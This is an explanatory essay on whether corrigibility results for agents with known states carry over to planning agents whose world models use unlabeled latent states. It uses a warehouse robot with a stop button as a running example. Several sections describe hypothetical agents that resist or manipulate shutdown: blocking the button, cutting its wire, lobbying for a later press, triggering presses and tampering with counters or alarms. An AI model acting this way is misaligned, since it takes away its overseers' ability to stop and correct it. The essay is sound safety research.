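# Ontology identification in learned world models, and whether classical corrigibility theory must wait for it

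## What is a latent world model, and what would it mean to identify its ontology?

A latent world model is a learned model that encodes observations, such as camera images, into a compact internal state and predicts how that state changes under actions. Researchers build these models so that robots and game-playing programs can compare the likely results of several actions before taking one. The internal state, or latent state, is a list of numbers learned in training, and humans don't assign a meaning to any of them. Kim (2026), in *Latent State Design for World Models Under Sufficiency Constraints*, sets three conditions for the name. The state has to summarize more than the current observation, evolve in a way that constrains what comes next, and reflect the consequences of actions. An image classifier doesn't qualify because it doesn't model change, and neither does a video generator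 that keeps no stable internal state.

In AI alignment, an ontology is the set of variables and concepts that a person or model uses to represent the world. A warehouse manager's ontology includes parcels, forklifts and stop buttons. A latent world model's ontology is whatever its numbers happen to represent, and ontology identification means finding which function of those numbers corresponds to a given human concept.

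The question arises because the most widely used AI systems today, language models, act without a written-down objective, whereas an agent that plans inside a latent world model has one. If such agents replace language models, older theory about explicit objectives becomes relevant again, including results on corrigibility (the property of accepting correction and shutdown without acting to prevent or cause them). That theory rests on the assumption that someone can write the objective in terms of known facts.

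### A robot in a warehouse

Take a robot that stacks parcels. Its true state has three variables,

$$s = (b, w, n),$$

where $b$ is 1 if someone has pressed the stop button and 0 if not, $w$ is 1 if the wire from the button to the motors is intact and 0 if not, and $n$ is the number of parcels stacked so far. A pressed button halts the robot only if the wire is intact. An engineer with access to $s$ could write most rules about stopping in a line or two.

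The robot's software has no access to $s$. Its camera produces an image $x$, and an encoder turns $x$ into a latent state $z$ of, say, 192 unlabeled numbers. The button might be represented by a single entry, by a faint pattern across half the vector that is mixed up with the lighting, or not at all. The wire is harder to represent because it may run behind a panel and never appear in an image. An encoder that takes a series of recent images and actions, as Kim's definition allows, could still represent the wire's state indirectly, because if a person pressed the button a moment ago and the arm is still moving, the wire is probably cut.

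### The parts of a planning agent

A planning agent has four parts. An encoder computes the latent state $z = h(x)$. Latent dynamics compute $z' = f(z, a)$, the latent state expected after action $a$. An objective assigns a cost or a reward to latent states. A planner searches for a sequence of actions whose predicted states score well.

Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026), in *LeWorldModel*, describe a system small enough to show all four. It has about 15 million parameters and trains on a single graphics processor in a few hours, from recordings of images and actions, with no rewards and no labels. The encoder compresses one video frame into 192 numbers. The predictor takes the recent latent states and an action and outputs the next latent state. To set a task, the user supplies a picture of the goal, for instance a block sitting in its target position. The same encoder turns that picture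 into a vector $z_g$, and the cost of a plan is the squared distance between $z_g$ and the state the model predicts for the end of the plan, $H$ steps ahead:

$$C(\hat z_H) = \|\hat z_H - z_g\|^2 .$$

The planner samples many action sequences at random, runs each through the predictor, keeps those with the lowest cost, samples new sequences close to them, and repeats. Prediction errors accumulate over long rollouts, so the robot executes only the first few actions, then takes a new image and plans again. Engineers call this loop model predictive control.

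No term in that formula stands for a block. The distance adds up differences over all 192 entries, whatever they track. Suppose the goal picture in the warehouse shows ten stacked parcels and, in the corner, an unpressed stop button. To the extent that the encoder registers the button, a plan that ends with it pressed lies further from the goal. Other things equal, the planner will then favour plans that leave the button unpressed, although nobody wrote or wanted a rule about it.

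An agent can also score plans with learned functions in place of a goal picture. TD-MPC2, a robot-control system from Hansen, Su and Wang (2023), in *TD-MPC2*, trains one network $R(z, a)$ to predict the immediate reward and another, $Q(z, a)$, to predict the total reward still to come. The planner looks for the actions that maximize

$$\sum_{k=0}^{H-1} \gamma^k R(z_k, a_k) + \gamma^H Q(z_H, a_H),$$

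where $\gamma$ is a discount factor slightly below 1 and the $Q$ term stands in for everything beyond the horizon. Hansen and colleagues ran this on 104 simulated control tasks with one set of training settings, and trained a single agent of 317 million parameters to perform 80 tasks. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still counts it among the strongest model-based agents for continuous control, with robustness and reliability in deployment as open problems.

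### What training makes the latent state keep

Whether $z$ encodes the button at all depends first on the training objective. Grouped by objective, latent world models fall into three broad families.

One family learns by reconstruction. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023) introduced DreamerV3, in which a decoder network has to rebuild the input image from the latent state, while other networks predict the reward and whether the episode continues. According to *MuDreamer* (2024), this means all information about the observations must pass through the model's hidden state. The latent state should therefore represent a visible button. But the pressure to represent a small button is weak, because it covers few pixels and an error there adds little to the loss.

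DreamerV3 is a planning agent only in a loose sense. A separate actor network, trained on trajectories that the world model generated, picks each action directly, "without lookahead planning", as Hafner and colleagues put it. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) classifies this as background planning and contrasts it with PlaNet, Dreamer's predecessor, which planned at the moment of decision. If someone adds a safety term to the objective, a decision-time planner applies it at the next plan, whereas Dreamer's behavior doesn't change until the actor is retrained.

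*Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) introduces MuZero, a game-playing system whose world model has no decoder. The model is trained to predict the reward, the value (the total reward expected from here on) and the policy (the move that a search would recommend). MuZero then runs a tree search over predicted hidden states, with 800 simulations per search in board games and 50 in Atari games. It matched its predecessor AlphaZero at Go, chess and shogi without access to the rules. Schrittwieser and colleagues acknowledge that the hidden state has "no semantics of environment state attached to it".

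Suppose the warehouse robot is trained this way, with a reward for each parcel, and the wire from its stop button has been cut and will not be repaired. In one situation the button is up, and in another a person has just pressed it. The robot keeps stacking in both. Rewards, values and best next moves are the same, so a latent state that merges the two situations has exactly the same loss as one that separates them. But a safety rule would depend on the one fact that differs, which is whether somebody has tried to stop the robot. A trained network may still represent the button's position, but the loss does not favor doing so.

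Kim's grouping of TD-MPC2 with MuZero, among models that keep only information relevant to value, is slightly too simple. Hansen and colleagues' loss also has a term that pulls the predicted latent state towards the encoding of the actual next observation, which brings TD-MPC2 close to models that predict in feature space. But an encoder could satisfy that term perfectly by mapping every image to the same vector. The term alone therefore doesn't make the encoder keep information about the button, and the argument about the cut wire probably applies to TD-MPC2 too.

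A joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA, predicts the encoding of an observation rather than its pixels. Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), in *V-JEPA 2*, trained such a model on more than a million hours of internet video by hiding patches of each clip and having the network predict the features of the hidden parts. They then froze the encoder and used less than 62 hours of robot recordings to train a predictor that takes actions as input. Using the model to plan towards goal images, robot arms picked up and placed objects in two laboratories that had contributed no training data. The argument for the method is that it uses the model's capacity for what can be predicted, such as the path of a moving object, rather than for what cannot, such as the position of every blade of grass in a field.

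It is hard to say in advance which side of that line a stop button falls on, because its state is hard to predict at one point and easy at another. The moment when a person presses it is almost impossible to predict from video, but the button then stays down, which is very easy to predict.

JEPA models also need protection against the same-vector solution, which the field calls collapse. LeWorldModel adds a second term to its loss,

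$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{pred}} + \lambda\,\mathrm{SIGReg}(Z),$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{pred}}$ is the prediction error and SIGReg measures how far the latent states in a batch depart from a bell-shaped cloud that spreads equally in all directions. The second term makes the encoder tell images apart, without settling which differences between them count. When Maes and colleagues trained a decoder on the finished model, to see what the latent states held, the predicted scenes had the right overall layout but had partly lost finer details such as the angle of the robot's gripper. A stop button across the room may well be a detail of that size.

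On Kim's account, a state that keeps more information is not automatically better. A state can support accurate prediction of future images but lack distinctions that matter for choosing actions, or be ample for control while leaving out most of the information in the image. To write a rule about shutdown, a designer needs the state to meet a further requirement, which none of the losses above includes.

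### Costs on predicted states

Yann LeCun co-authored both LeWorldModel and V-JEPA 2, which build parts of a larger design he has promoted since 2022. His Harvard lecture *Objective-Driven AI* (2024) describes six modules in that design. Perception estimates the state of the world, the world model predicts future states, a cost module scores them, an actor searches for the best action sequence, a short-term memory stores past states and their costs, and a configurator sets up the other modules for the task. According to Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason*, every module is differentiable, so a planner can calculate how a small change to each action would affect the cost and adjust the actions accordingly.

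The cost has two components. A task objective measures the distance to the goal. Guardrail objectives, which LeCun describes as immutable terms that ensure safety, apply to every predicted state along the way. In symbols, the planner solves roughly

$$\min_{a_0,\dots,a_{H-1}} \; C_{\text{task}}(z_H) + \sum_{t=1}^{H} C_{\text{guard}}(z_t), \qquad z_{t+1} = f(z_t, a_t).$$

For long tasks, LeCun stacks several world models, with guardrails at every level. In a trip from an office in New York to Paris, the top level covers reaching the airport and catching a plane, while lower levels cover getting down to the street and finding a taxi.

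LeCun wants systems that are safe "by design, not by fine-tuning", and an explicit cost that the planner must minimize at every decision gives designers a more definite means of control than anything a language model offers. A commenter in the LessWrong thread *Yann LeCun, A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* pointed out that such an agent is "an optimizer by design", so its safety depends mainly on specifying the cost well, and naive choices such as penalizing human pain could end in catastrophe.

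In the notation of LeCun (2022), perception computes $s[0] = \mathrm{Enc}(x)$ and the cost module computes $C(s[0])$, so whichever guardrail we choose has to work from the encoding. A guardrail against tampering with the stop button needs $b$ and $w$, but its input is 192 unlabelled numbers. With several levels of world model there are several such vectors, and the button has to be located in each one where a guardrail about it applies.

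### The diamond maximizer

Alignment researchers had posed this problem for idealized agents. Arbital's *Ontology identification problem*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, asks how one would write a program that, given unlimited computing power, turns as much of the universe as possible into diamond. This goal was chosen to avoid disputes about human values, since diamond has a precise definition: carbon atoms covalently bound to four other carbon atoms. A programmer could still fail through ignorance of two different things.

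Arbital uses "unknown substrate" for ignorance about the world and "unknown representation" for ignorance about the agent. In the first case, the programmer may not know what diamonds are ultimately made of, since there may be something beneath the quarks that make up the six protons in a carbon nucleus. In the second, the programmer may know exactly what a diamond is but not where the agent's model represents diamonds.

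Arbital uses AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every program capable of predicting its sensory input, to illustrate the problem. The best of these programs might contain a model of the world accurate to the atom, but the only part with a known meaning is the output, which has to match the signal from the agent's webcam. A programmer can therefore specify a goal only in terms of webcam images, not the objects they show, and an agent that maximizes pictures of diamonds will do best by seizing the webcam and feeding it pictures. Similarly, if a guardrail in the warehouse penalizes images in which the button looks pressed, the robot can satisfy it by stacking parcels in front of the button.

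Arbital describes a convenient hypothetical model in which every carbon atom is a token of type 6, followed by a list of the atoms it is bound to. Counting diamond would then take a few lines of code. Learned latent states have no such tokens. DreamerV3 learned to collect diamonds in the video game Minecraft from scratch and without human demonstrations, but the game software supplied the reward, so nobody had to find the diamonds in the latent state.

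Arbital also treats goals that lose their meaning when an agent's model changes, and expects a more efficient way of representing diamonds to come along well before any new physics does. For the warehouse robot, the substrate is hardly in doubt at all: everyone agrees on what a pressed button is. The representation is the whole difficulty. To identify the button is to find a function $g$ such that

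$$g(h(x)) = b$$

across the situations the robot can meet. A planner needs more than that, because it scores states that came out of the dynamics and never passed through the encoder. So $g(f(z, a))$ must also give the value that $b$ will have after action $a$. Identifying the whole ontology would mean doing the same for the wire, the parcels and every other concept a person might want to use in an objective. And if training has merged the pressed button with the unpressed one, as a loss built only on reward allows, no such $g$ exists for anyone to find.

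## Which facts about the world must the classical corrigibility results be able to name?

The classical results on corrigibility differ widely in what they refer to. One needs little more than a single bit from a stop button, while another needs to know what a plan is worth to the person watching. The warehouse robot, with its true state $s = (b, w, n)$ for button, wire and parcels, is a convenient test for all of them. Suppose that the wire from the button also runs to the robot's computer, so that the software receives a one-bit signal

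$$d = b\,w,$$

which is 1 when someone has pressed the button and the wire is intact. The current value of $d$ sits in an input register, where any program can read it. The value $d$ would have after some action the robot is considering is a prediction, so it has to come out of the latent state, but old logs of $d$ supply labels for training such a readout. The wire is the hard case. When $d = 0$, the software can't tell an unpressed button from a pressed button on a cut wire, so $w$ has to be found in the latent state, and no log contains its value.

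### Utility indifference

*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) posed the shutdown problem for an agent that maximizes expected utility. The paper lists five desiderata for the agent's utility function, which assigns a number to each course of events. The function should make the agent shut down when someone presses a shutdown button. It should give the agent no reason to prevent a press and no reason to cause one. It should lead the agent to build subagents and successors only if they also obey shutdown commands. Otherwise, the agent should pursue its normal goal.

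In their model, the agent takes an action $a_1$, receives an observation $o$, and then takes a final action $a_2$. Observations in the set Press indicate that someone has pressed the button. The programmers must work out how to combine a utility function for normal work, $U_N$, which they don't fully trust, with another, $U_S$, which rewards shutting down.

If the agent simply switches from $U_N$ to $U_S$ when the button is pressed, whether it tries to hasten or delay the press depends on which function it expects to yield more utility. Holtman (2020), in *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, simulated this with an agent that runs a car factory. The agent gets a reward of 2 for each petrol car before people press a "stop petrol cars" button and −2 afterwards, and always gets 1 for an electric car. It can give up one car in ten to lobby for an earlier or later press. At every level of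 lobbying power above zero that Holtman tried, it lobbied for a later press. When he raised the reward for electric cars after the press to 2, the agent stopped lobbying, and at 2.5 it lobbied for an earlier press.

Utility indifference has the agent compute the right balance itself. In the version that Soares and colleagues analyze,

$$U(a_1,o,a_2)=\begin{cases}U_N(a_1,o,a_2) & \text{if } o\notin \text{Press}\\ U_S(a_1,o,a_2)+f(a_1) & \text{if } o\in \text{Press,}\end{cases}$$

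$$f(a_1)=\mathbb{E}[U_N\mid O\notin \text{Press};a_1]-\mathbb{E}[U_S\mid O\in \text{Press};a_1].$$

After a press, $f$ adds the utility the agent would have expected without one and subtracts the utility it expects from shutting down. The expected utility of $a_1$ is then $\mathbb{E}[U_N\mid O\notin\text{Press};a_1]$, however likely a press is.

Suppose the robot will stack ten parcels if left alone, but there is a 50% chance that someone presses the button. Each parcel is worth 1 and shutdown is worth 0. If the robot parks a pallet in front of the button, it stacks one fewer parcel but prevents a press. Without $f$, working normally has an expected value of 5 and blocking the button 9. With $f$, the values are 10 and 9, so the robot leaves the button alone. After a press, nothing the robot can still do changes $f$, so the robot shuts down.

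Press is a set of observations rather than states, so the register holding $d$ is enough to trigger the switch. But the robot needs $f$ while it is planning, so it has to predict both $d$ and the parcel count for each candidate action. These predictions must be probabilistic, because a predictor that outputs a single next state, as LeWorldModel's does, gives a press a probability of either 0 or 1, which leaves one of the two expectations in $f$ undefined.

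$U_S$ can require far more. In the simplest case, a shutdown is a command to the robot's own motors. But Soares and colleagues also consider an agent halfway through constructing a building when the signal comes. Stopping all its heavy machinery at once might endanger people nearby, and dismantling the work safely could take days. A robot holding a parcel above someone's head poses the same problem on a smaller scale, and a $U_S$ that handles it must refer to people and loads.

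The guarantee also has a flaw that even perfect identification would not fix. Suppose a shortcut through the cable duct would cut the wire and gain the robot a tenth of a parcel. The robot takes the shortcut because it scores 10.1, compared with 10 for leaving the wire intact. A huge penalty in $U_S$ for cutting the wire changes nothing, because $f$ compensates the robot for whatever $U_S$ subtracts. For the same reason, as Soares and colleagues prove, the agent won't give up even the smallest amount of utility to make the machines it builds respond to the button. A penalty in $U_N$ would affect the robot's choice, but the engineer would then have to locate $w$. Soares and colleagues advise against such penalties because the agent still gains from finding a way around the definition.

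The agent also has a perverse incentive to cause button presses. In an example from Soares and colleagues, an agent gets 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. Watching the coin is worth 5. Building a small mechanical arm that presses the button on tails is worth 10, because the agent evaluates its options as if the button won't be pressed, and with the arm in place, no press means heads. Soares and colleagues suggest that counterfactual reasoning might fix this. A rule that counts only a person's press would have to distinguish a person's hand from the mechanical arm, which $d$ can't do because it is 1 in both cases.

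The first version of the technique ran into the identification problem. *Utility indifference* (Armstrong, 2010) makes an agent indifferent to an event $X$, preferably a quantum measurement, which the designers connect to explosives that would destroy the agent. The event is easy to read, but the correction compares worlds that share the same history up to $X$, and Armstrong thought humans were unlikely to be able to sort possible worlds this way. He wrote that the AI would be much better at it, though leaving the job to the AI could be dangerous.

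Holtman later proved, for a mathematical model of an agent and its universe, that an improved design meets all five desiderata, including obedient successors. The proof covers a large set of non-hostile universes, but a hostile one may contain forces strong enough to break the safety features. His reward function takes a world state that holds "the entire information content of the universe", a very different input from 192 unlabelled numbers. Other attempts at the shutdown problem include Hudson's corrigibility transformation and Thornley's proposal to give agents preferences only between trajectories of equal length.

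### The off-switch game

An indifferent agent has no reason to keep its button working. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, looked for conditions under which an agent would have one. Their robot tries to maximize a human's utility without knowing exactly what it is. It can carry out an action $a$ immediately, which yields $U_a$. It can switch itself off, which yields 0. Or it can propose $a$ and wait, in which case the human either allows the action or switches the robot off. The robot's incentive to wait is

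$$\Delta=\mathbb{E}[\pi(U_a)\,U_a]-\max\{\mathbb{E}[U_a],0\},$$

where $\pi(U_a)$ is the probability that the human allows an action worth $U_a$.

Suppose the robot is considering moving a pallet across an aisle and believes there is a 60% chance that the move is worth +10 to the supervisor and a 40% chance that it is worth −10. Acting at once has an expected value of 2. A supervisor who always decides correctly allows the move only if it is good, so waiting is worth $0.6 \times 10 = 6$, and $\Delta = 6 - 2 = 4$. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that with a rational human $\Delta$ is never negative, and that it is positive whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad.

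The result weakens if the supervisor makes mistakes. If she decides correctly with probability $q$ in both cases, then $\Delta = 10q - 6$, and below 60% accuracy the robot does better by ignoring her. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example that a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes the result as a fine balance, in which a robot too sure of what an irrational human wants has less reason to allow a shutdown, while a very uncertain one defers so much that it is of little use.

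The button matters little in this theorem because the robot can read the supervisor's actual response from $d$. The robot does have to find whatever in the latent state makes moving the pallet good or bad for her, such as a blocked fire exit. It also has to model her decision as depending on the merits of the plan. If it modelled her as stopping it at random half the time, waiting would be worth 1 and acting would be worth 2.

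The wire matters here in a way it doesn't under indifference. If $w = 0$, a press has no effect, and waiting is worth 2, the same as acting. Mending the wire raises the value of waiting to 6, so the robot should accept a loss of up to 4 to repair it. Soares and colleagues describe corrigibility as including a tendency to repair safety measures, and this agent has that tendency, provided its model represents the wire. If the latent state merges the cut wire with the intact one, the planner computes no gain from mending it.

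### Safe interruptibility

Orseau and Armstrong's safe interruptibility, from 2016, addresses what an agent learns from being stopped. A supervisor sometimes overrides the agent's actions during training, for instance by steering a robot away from a loading door. If the agent learns that the door leads to interruptions and lost reward, it may start avoiding the door or the supervisor. With $\pi$ for the agent's own policy and $\pi_{\text{INT}}$ for the override, the executed policy is

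$$\theta_t I(h)\,\pi_{\text{INT}}+(1-\theta_t I(h))\,\pi,$$

where $I(h)$ indicates how strongly the history $h$ calls for an interruption and $\theta_t$ limits how often one actually happens. An agent is safely interruptible if, despite the interruptions, it learns the behavior that would be optimal without them.

Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning, a standard learning algorithm, already has this property. Q-learning estimates the value of an action as if the best available action will follow, even when a supervisor forces a different one. Sarsa, a related algorithm, uses the action that did follow, so interruptions affect its estimates, but a small modification prevents this.

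For the warehouse robot, a few lines of code outside the model can replace the motor command with "stop" whenever $d = 1$, so nobody has to find the button in the latent state. The learner still needs a state rich enough to support correct values, but it needs that to do the job at all.

A robot that plans with a learned model must also log the command that the override executed ("stop") instead of the command the robot issued ("drive forward"). Otherwise, the world model will learn that driving fails after someone presses the button, and the planner will have a reason to keep people away from the button. Even with the correct logs, the theorem concerns only what the agent learns from interruptions. It gives the robot no reason to repair the wire or to warn anyone that it is broken.

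### Utility over a learned model

Bill Hibbard's model-based utility functions, proposed in 2012, come closest to the latent case. Hibbard was concerned with agents that delude themselves by tampering with their own observations, like the diamond maximizer that feeds pictures to its webcam. His remedy computes utility in two steps. The agent first infers a model $M$ of the environment from its history $h$ of actions and observations, and then evaluates the states of that model:

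$$U(h)=\mathbb{E}\big[u(\hat s)\mid h, M\big].$$

Covering the camera doesn't help such an agent if its model correctly represents a covered camera and an unstacked pile of parcels.

The designer has to write $u$ before the agent has learned $M$, when the variables of $M$ don't yet exist. Hibbard therefore expressed $u$ as specifications to be matched to structures in the learned model, and accepted that these build in assumptions about the environment. A specification for the button might describe a red disc that moves inward when a hand touches it, after which the motors stop. Every variable in $u$ needs a match, so a rule about $b$, $w$ and $n$ requires finding all three. This matching is ontology identification, done as a step in building the agent, and Hibbard's proposal has no procedure for doing it on a vector of 192 numbers.

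### Holtman's counterfactual planning

Holtman's (2021) design in *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* is the most promising case for leaving the button out of the latent state. The agent acts, collects observations and trains a predictor in a learning world, which may be the real one. It works out the best policy in a planning world, which is a simulation built from that predictor. The designer can deliberately make the planning world inaccurate in a useful way.

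For a stop button, the agent's policy is

$$\pi(o,s,m)=\begin{cases}\pi_p^*(s) & \text{if } m=\text{go}\\ \text{Null} & \text{if } m=\text{stop,}\end{cases}$$

where $o$ is the record of past observations, $\pi_p^*$ is the best policy in the planning world, and Null is the action of doing nothing. The mode $m$ changes permanently to "stop" if the test `stop_pressed(s)` returns true, if the agent has run for too long, or if the utility it expects to achieve exceeds a cap. The planning world has no such mode. A press there leaves the simulated agent free to carry on, so the planner gains nothing directly by preventing one.

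An engineer can implement `stop_pressed(s)` by checking whether $d = 1$, because the interlock runs only in the learning world, on the inputs the robot actually receives. Nobody has to find the button in the state, even though the test takes a state as its input.

This depends on where the stopping happens. In Holtman's design the software stops the agent by issuing Null, but the warehouse button halts the motors directly, so the predictor learns the halt as part of the physics. The planning world will then include the halt, which gives the agent an incentive to prevent a press. The engineer could route the stop through the software, giving up a hardware safeguard, or could find $b$ in the latent state and edit its effect out of the predictions.

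The reward function $R(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})$ is harder to keep outside the model because the planner applies it to states that exist only in the planning world. Holtman expects these states may be "almost a black box", so he uses sensor readings instead. The function $sr$ extracts the readings from a real state, and $srp$ extracts the corresponding readings from a planning state. The two sets of readings have to agree approximately whatever action the agent takes. The robot would need a counter at the end of the line and a readout trained to predict the counter's value from $z$.

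A reward defined this way makes the agent, in Holtman's words, "an input register value optimizer". It can raise the predicted count by stacking parcels, by waving a gripper in front of the counter, or by altering the computer that receives the count. Holtman proposes capping the reward and placing alarm sensors around the counter and the computer. If the penalty for an alarm is 200 times the most that tampering could gain, even a plan with a 99% chance of avoiding the alarm has an expected penalty of twice that gain. This scheme needs only sensor readings, but Holtman acknowledges that a clever agent might find an easy way to fool the alarms. If the planning world listed physical objects and their positions, a program could check the list for intruders, but someone would first have to obtain such a list from the model.

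An agent can also have indirect incentives to control the button. Holtman imagines an agent, rewarded for making paperclips, that considers threatening people to get their help. It may predict that threats work better if it first blocks access to the button. Removing the button's effect from the planning world doesn't prevent this, because the people in that world still affect the outcome. Holtman relies on overseers to notice the move and press the button first, with the cap on expected utility as a backup. The overseers would have to locate both the people and the button in the latent state to spot the move in a predicted plan before the agent acts.

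### Nayebi's five utility heads

The result with the longest list of facts is also the most ambitious. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, replaces the single balancing term with five separate utilities, or heads, and adds them up:

$$U_A=\sum_{i=1}^{5}\alpha_i U_i,\qquad \alpha_1>\alpha_2>\alpha_3>\alpha_4>\alpha_5>0.$$

$U_1$ rewards waiting for approval. $U_2$ penalizes any change in the expected chance that the off switch works. $U_3$ is +1 if every message the agent sends is true, and −1 otherwise. $U_4$ penalizes side effects, measured by how much an action alters the agent's ability to achieve a set of other goals. $U_5$ is the ordinary task, with values between $-B$ and $B$. The weights are set far enough apart, for example $\alpha_1>\alpha_3+\tfrac12\alpha_4+B\alpha_5$, that no gain on the task can outweigh a failure to wait.

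Nayebi proves that in a one-round off-switch game, where the human and the agent each see only part of the true state, every optimal policy waits, sends only true messages, minimizes its side effects and pursues the task within those limits. The first head depends only on the agent's own action, so it can be computed without the latent state. The task head can use the parcel counter.

The truth head requires more facts about the world. Nayebi gives each message a truth set, the combinations of true state and agent observation for which the message holds. The truth set for "the wire is intact" contains every combination with $w = 1$, so grading that message requires the actual value of $w$. Each additional subject the robot can talk about adds another required fact. A robot that sends no messages gets the maximum score on this head, but the supervisor then has to decide without its help.

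The switch head depends on a predicate called ButtonFunctional. With $F$ for the true transition function,

$$\text{ButtonFunctional}(S)=\mathbf 1\big[F(S,\text{wait},\text{OFF})\in\mathcal S_{\text{sd}}\big],$$

so the switch works in state $S$ if waiting and receiving an OFF reply leads into the shutdown region $\mathcal S_{\text{sd}}$. But Nayebi defines that region as the set of all states that result from the agent switching itself off, or from waiting and receiving an OFF reply. Every state $F(S,\text{wait},\text{OFF})$ belongs to it by definition, and the predicate is true everywhere.

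If the wire is cut and the supervisor presses the button, the robot drives on, but its state still counts as shutdown. $U_2$ is therefore 0 whatever happens to the wire. The one-round theorem still holds, because its proof uses only that waiting doesn't disable the switch. A head that protected the switch would need an independent definition of "off", such as no current in the motors, and a prediction of whether pressing the button would turn the robot off in that sense. That prediction depends on $w$.

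Nayebi also bounds the damage when the heads are learned imperfectly. Let $\varepsilon_{\text{model}}$ be the largest error in the learned total utility over all possible histories, and $\varepsilon_{\text{ctrl}}$ the amount by which the agent's policy falls short of the best one. Then

$$\Pr(\text{failure})\le\Big(\frac1{\Delta_1}+\frac1{\Delta_2}+\frac1{\Delta_3}\Big)\,(\varepsilon_{\text{ctrl}}+4\,\varepsilon_{\text{model}}),$$

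where a failure means acting without approval, switching itself off, lying or causing avoidable side effects, and the safety margins $\Delta_i$ come from the gaps between the weights.

Weights of 16, 12, 8, 4 and 1, with $B = 1$ and a largest side-effect penalty of 1, satisfy the conditions if that penalty is all or nothing. The margins are then 10, 10 and 2, and the bracket is 0.7. With perfect planning and a worst error of 0.01, the chance of failure is at most 2.8%. But if the robot misreads the wire in one history out of ten thousand, so that a lie about the wire scores +1 instead of −1, the total utility in that history is off by $2 \times 8 = 16$. The bound on the probability of failure rises to 44.8, which is uninformative because a probability can't exceed 1.

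The theorems assume a limit on the worst error over all histories, but the paper's abstract states the guarantee for heads learned to a given mean-squared error. By that measure this truth head is excellent, with a mean-squared error of 0.0004 if all histories are equally common. The difference matters because an agent that searches for high-scoring plans may find the one history where the readout fails.

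The extension to many rounds adds a condition that few planners would meet. Each margin must exceed $2B_{\max}\gamma/(1-\gamma)$, where $B_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward in a round and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. For the weights above, this requires $\gamma$ to be below about 0.024. According to Nayebi's appendix, suitable weights can satisfy the condition for $\gamma$ up to about a third, and rewards should be clipped for larger $\gamma$. But the required order of the weights lowers that limit to one ninth, because $B_{\max}$ is more than four times $\alpha_4$ and $\Delta_3$ is less than $\alpha_4$. TD-MPC2 plans with a discount factor close to 1, well above either limit.

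Nayebi concludes that the remaining problem is the standard machine-learning one of estimating the heads accurately. For language models, he suggests stand-ins such as the probability of a stop token, or factual accuracy checked against retrieved documents. A robot with a latent world model would need a reliable readout of an unlabelled wire.

For the warehouse robot, the requirements are these:

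| Result | Facts its objective or proof refers to | Readable outside the latent state | To be located in the latent state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility indifference | Press signal, normal task, what counts as shutdown | Current $d$; the robot's own stop command | Predicted $d$ and parcel count; people, loads and other machines if shutdown covers them |
| Off-switch game | Value of the proposed action to the human; how she decides | Her actual response | Whatever makes the action good or bad for her; her likely response; $w$, for a reason to mend the wire |
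| Safe interruptibility | When to interrupt, executed actions, reward | All three | Nothing about the button; enough state to learn correct values |
| Model-based utility functions | Every variable in the utility function | None | All of them, for instance $b$, $w$ and $n$ |
| Counterfactual planning | `stop_pressed(s)`; reward over states | Current $d$, if software does the stopping | Predicted sensor readings for the reward; people and button, to detect indirect incentives |
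| Five utility heads | Waiting, working switch, truth of messages, side effects, task | Waiting | $w$; every fact the messages mention; the goals used to measure side effects; predicted parcel count |

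## What must hold before a theorem about known states applies to learned features?

The classical theorems do not depend on what the states are called. If an engineer renamed every state of the warehouse robot and updated the transition rules and utility function to match, every plan would keep its score and every proof would still hold. A perfect latent world model would be a renaming of this kind.

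Write $r$ for the map from true states to latent states, by way of the camera and the encoder. As before, $F$ is the world's transition function and $f$ is the latent dynamics. Suppose that $r$ is one-to-one, so that no two states share a latent state, and that

$$f(r(s),a)=r(F(s,a))$$

for every state $s$ and action $a$. In words, predicting the result of an action gives the same latent state as taking the action and encoding what follows. Any utility function $u$ over true states then has a counterpart over latent states,

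$$\tilde u(z)=u(r^{-1}(z)).$$

If the robot starts in state $s_0$, its latent state is $r(s_0)$. After action $a_0$ the model predicts $f(r(s_0),a_0)$, which equals $r(s_1)$, and the same holds at each later step of the plan. The latent utility at step $t$ is $\tilde u(r(s_t))=u(r^{-1}(r(s_t)))=u(s_t)$. Each sequence of actions therefore has the same total utility in the model as in the world, so a policy that is optimal for $u$ over true states is also optimal for $\tilde u$ over latent states. If the world involves chance, the same argument applies to transition probabilities.

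Ravindran and Barto's *Approximate Homomorphisms* uses a more general map, called an MDP homomorphism. An MDP, or Markov decision process, is the standard model of sequential choice, with states, actions, transition probabilities and rewards. An MDP homomorphism may merge states that behave alike, and an optimal policy in the smaller model still yields an optimal policy in the original. *Continuous MDP Homomorphisms and Homomorphic Policy Gradient* (2022) extends the result on optimal values to continuous states and actions, which is the case that applies to vectors of real numbers.

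The results on utility indifference and the off-switch game compare expected utilities, so they carry over to latent states. Their flaws carry over too. An indifferent robot that would cut its own wire for a tenth of a parcel will still do so when its states are described in latent coordinates. The argument doesn't supply $\tilde u$, however. The formula for $\tilde u$ contains $r^{-1}$, so an engineer can write $\tilde u$ down only if she knows which latent state corresponds to which situation.

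### Four states with shuffled codes

Drop the parcel count, which leaves the button $b$ and the wire $w$, and give the robot three commands. "Mend" repairs the wire. "Shortcut" takes the robot through the cable duct and cuts the wire. "Carry on" changes neither. If the button is down and the wire is intact, the motors have no power and no command has any effect. The encoder gives each state a two-digit code, and the engineer assigns utilities:

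| Situation | $(b,w)$ | Code | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal work | (0, 1) | 00 | 1 |
| Halted by a press | (1, 1) | 10 | 0 |
| Working with a dead button | (0, 0) | 11 | −1 |
| Ignoring a press | (1, 0) | 01 | −10 |

When the robot is ignoring a press, mending the wire moves it from code 01 to code 10 and raises the value in the last column from −10 to 0. The robot therefore mends the wire, and the press takes effect. A planner that uses only the codes and the last column makes the same choice as the robot in all four states.

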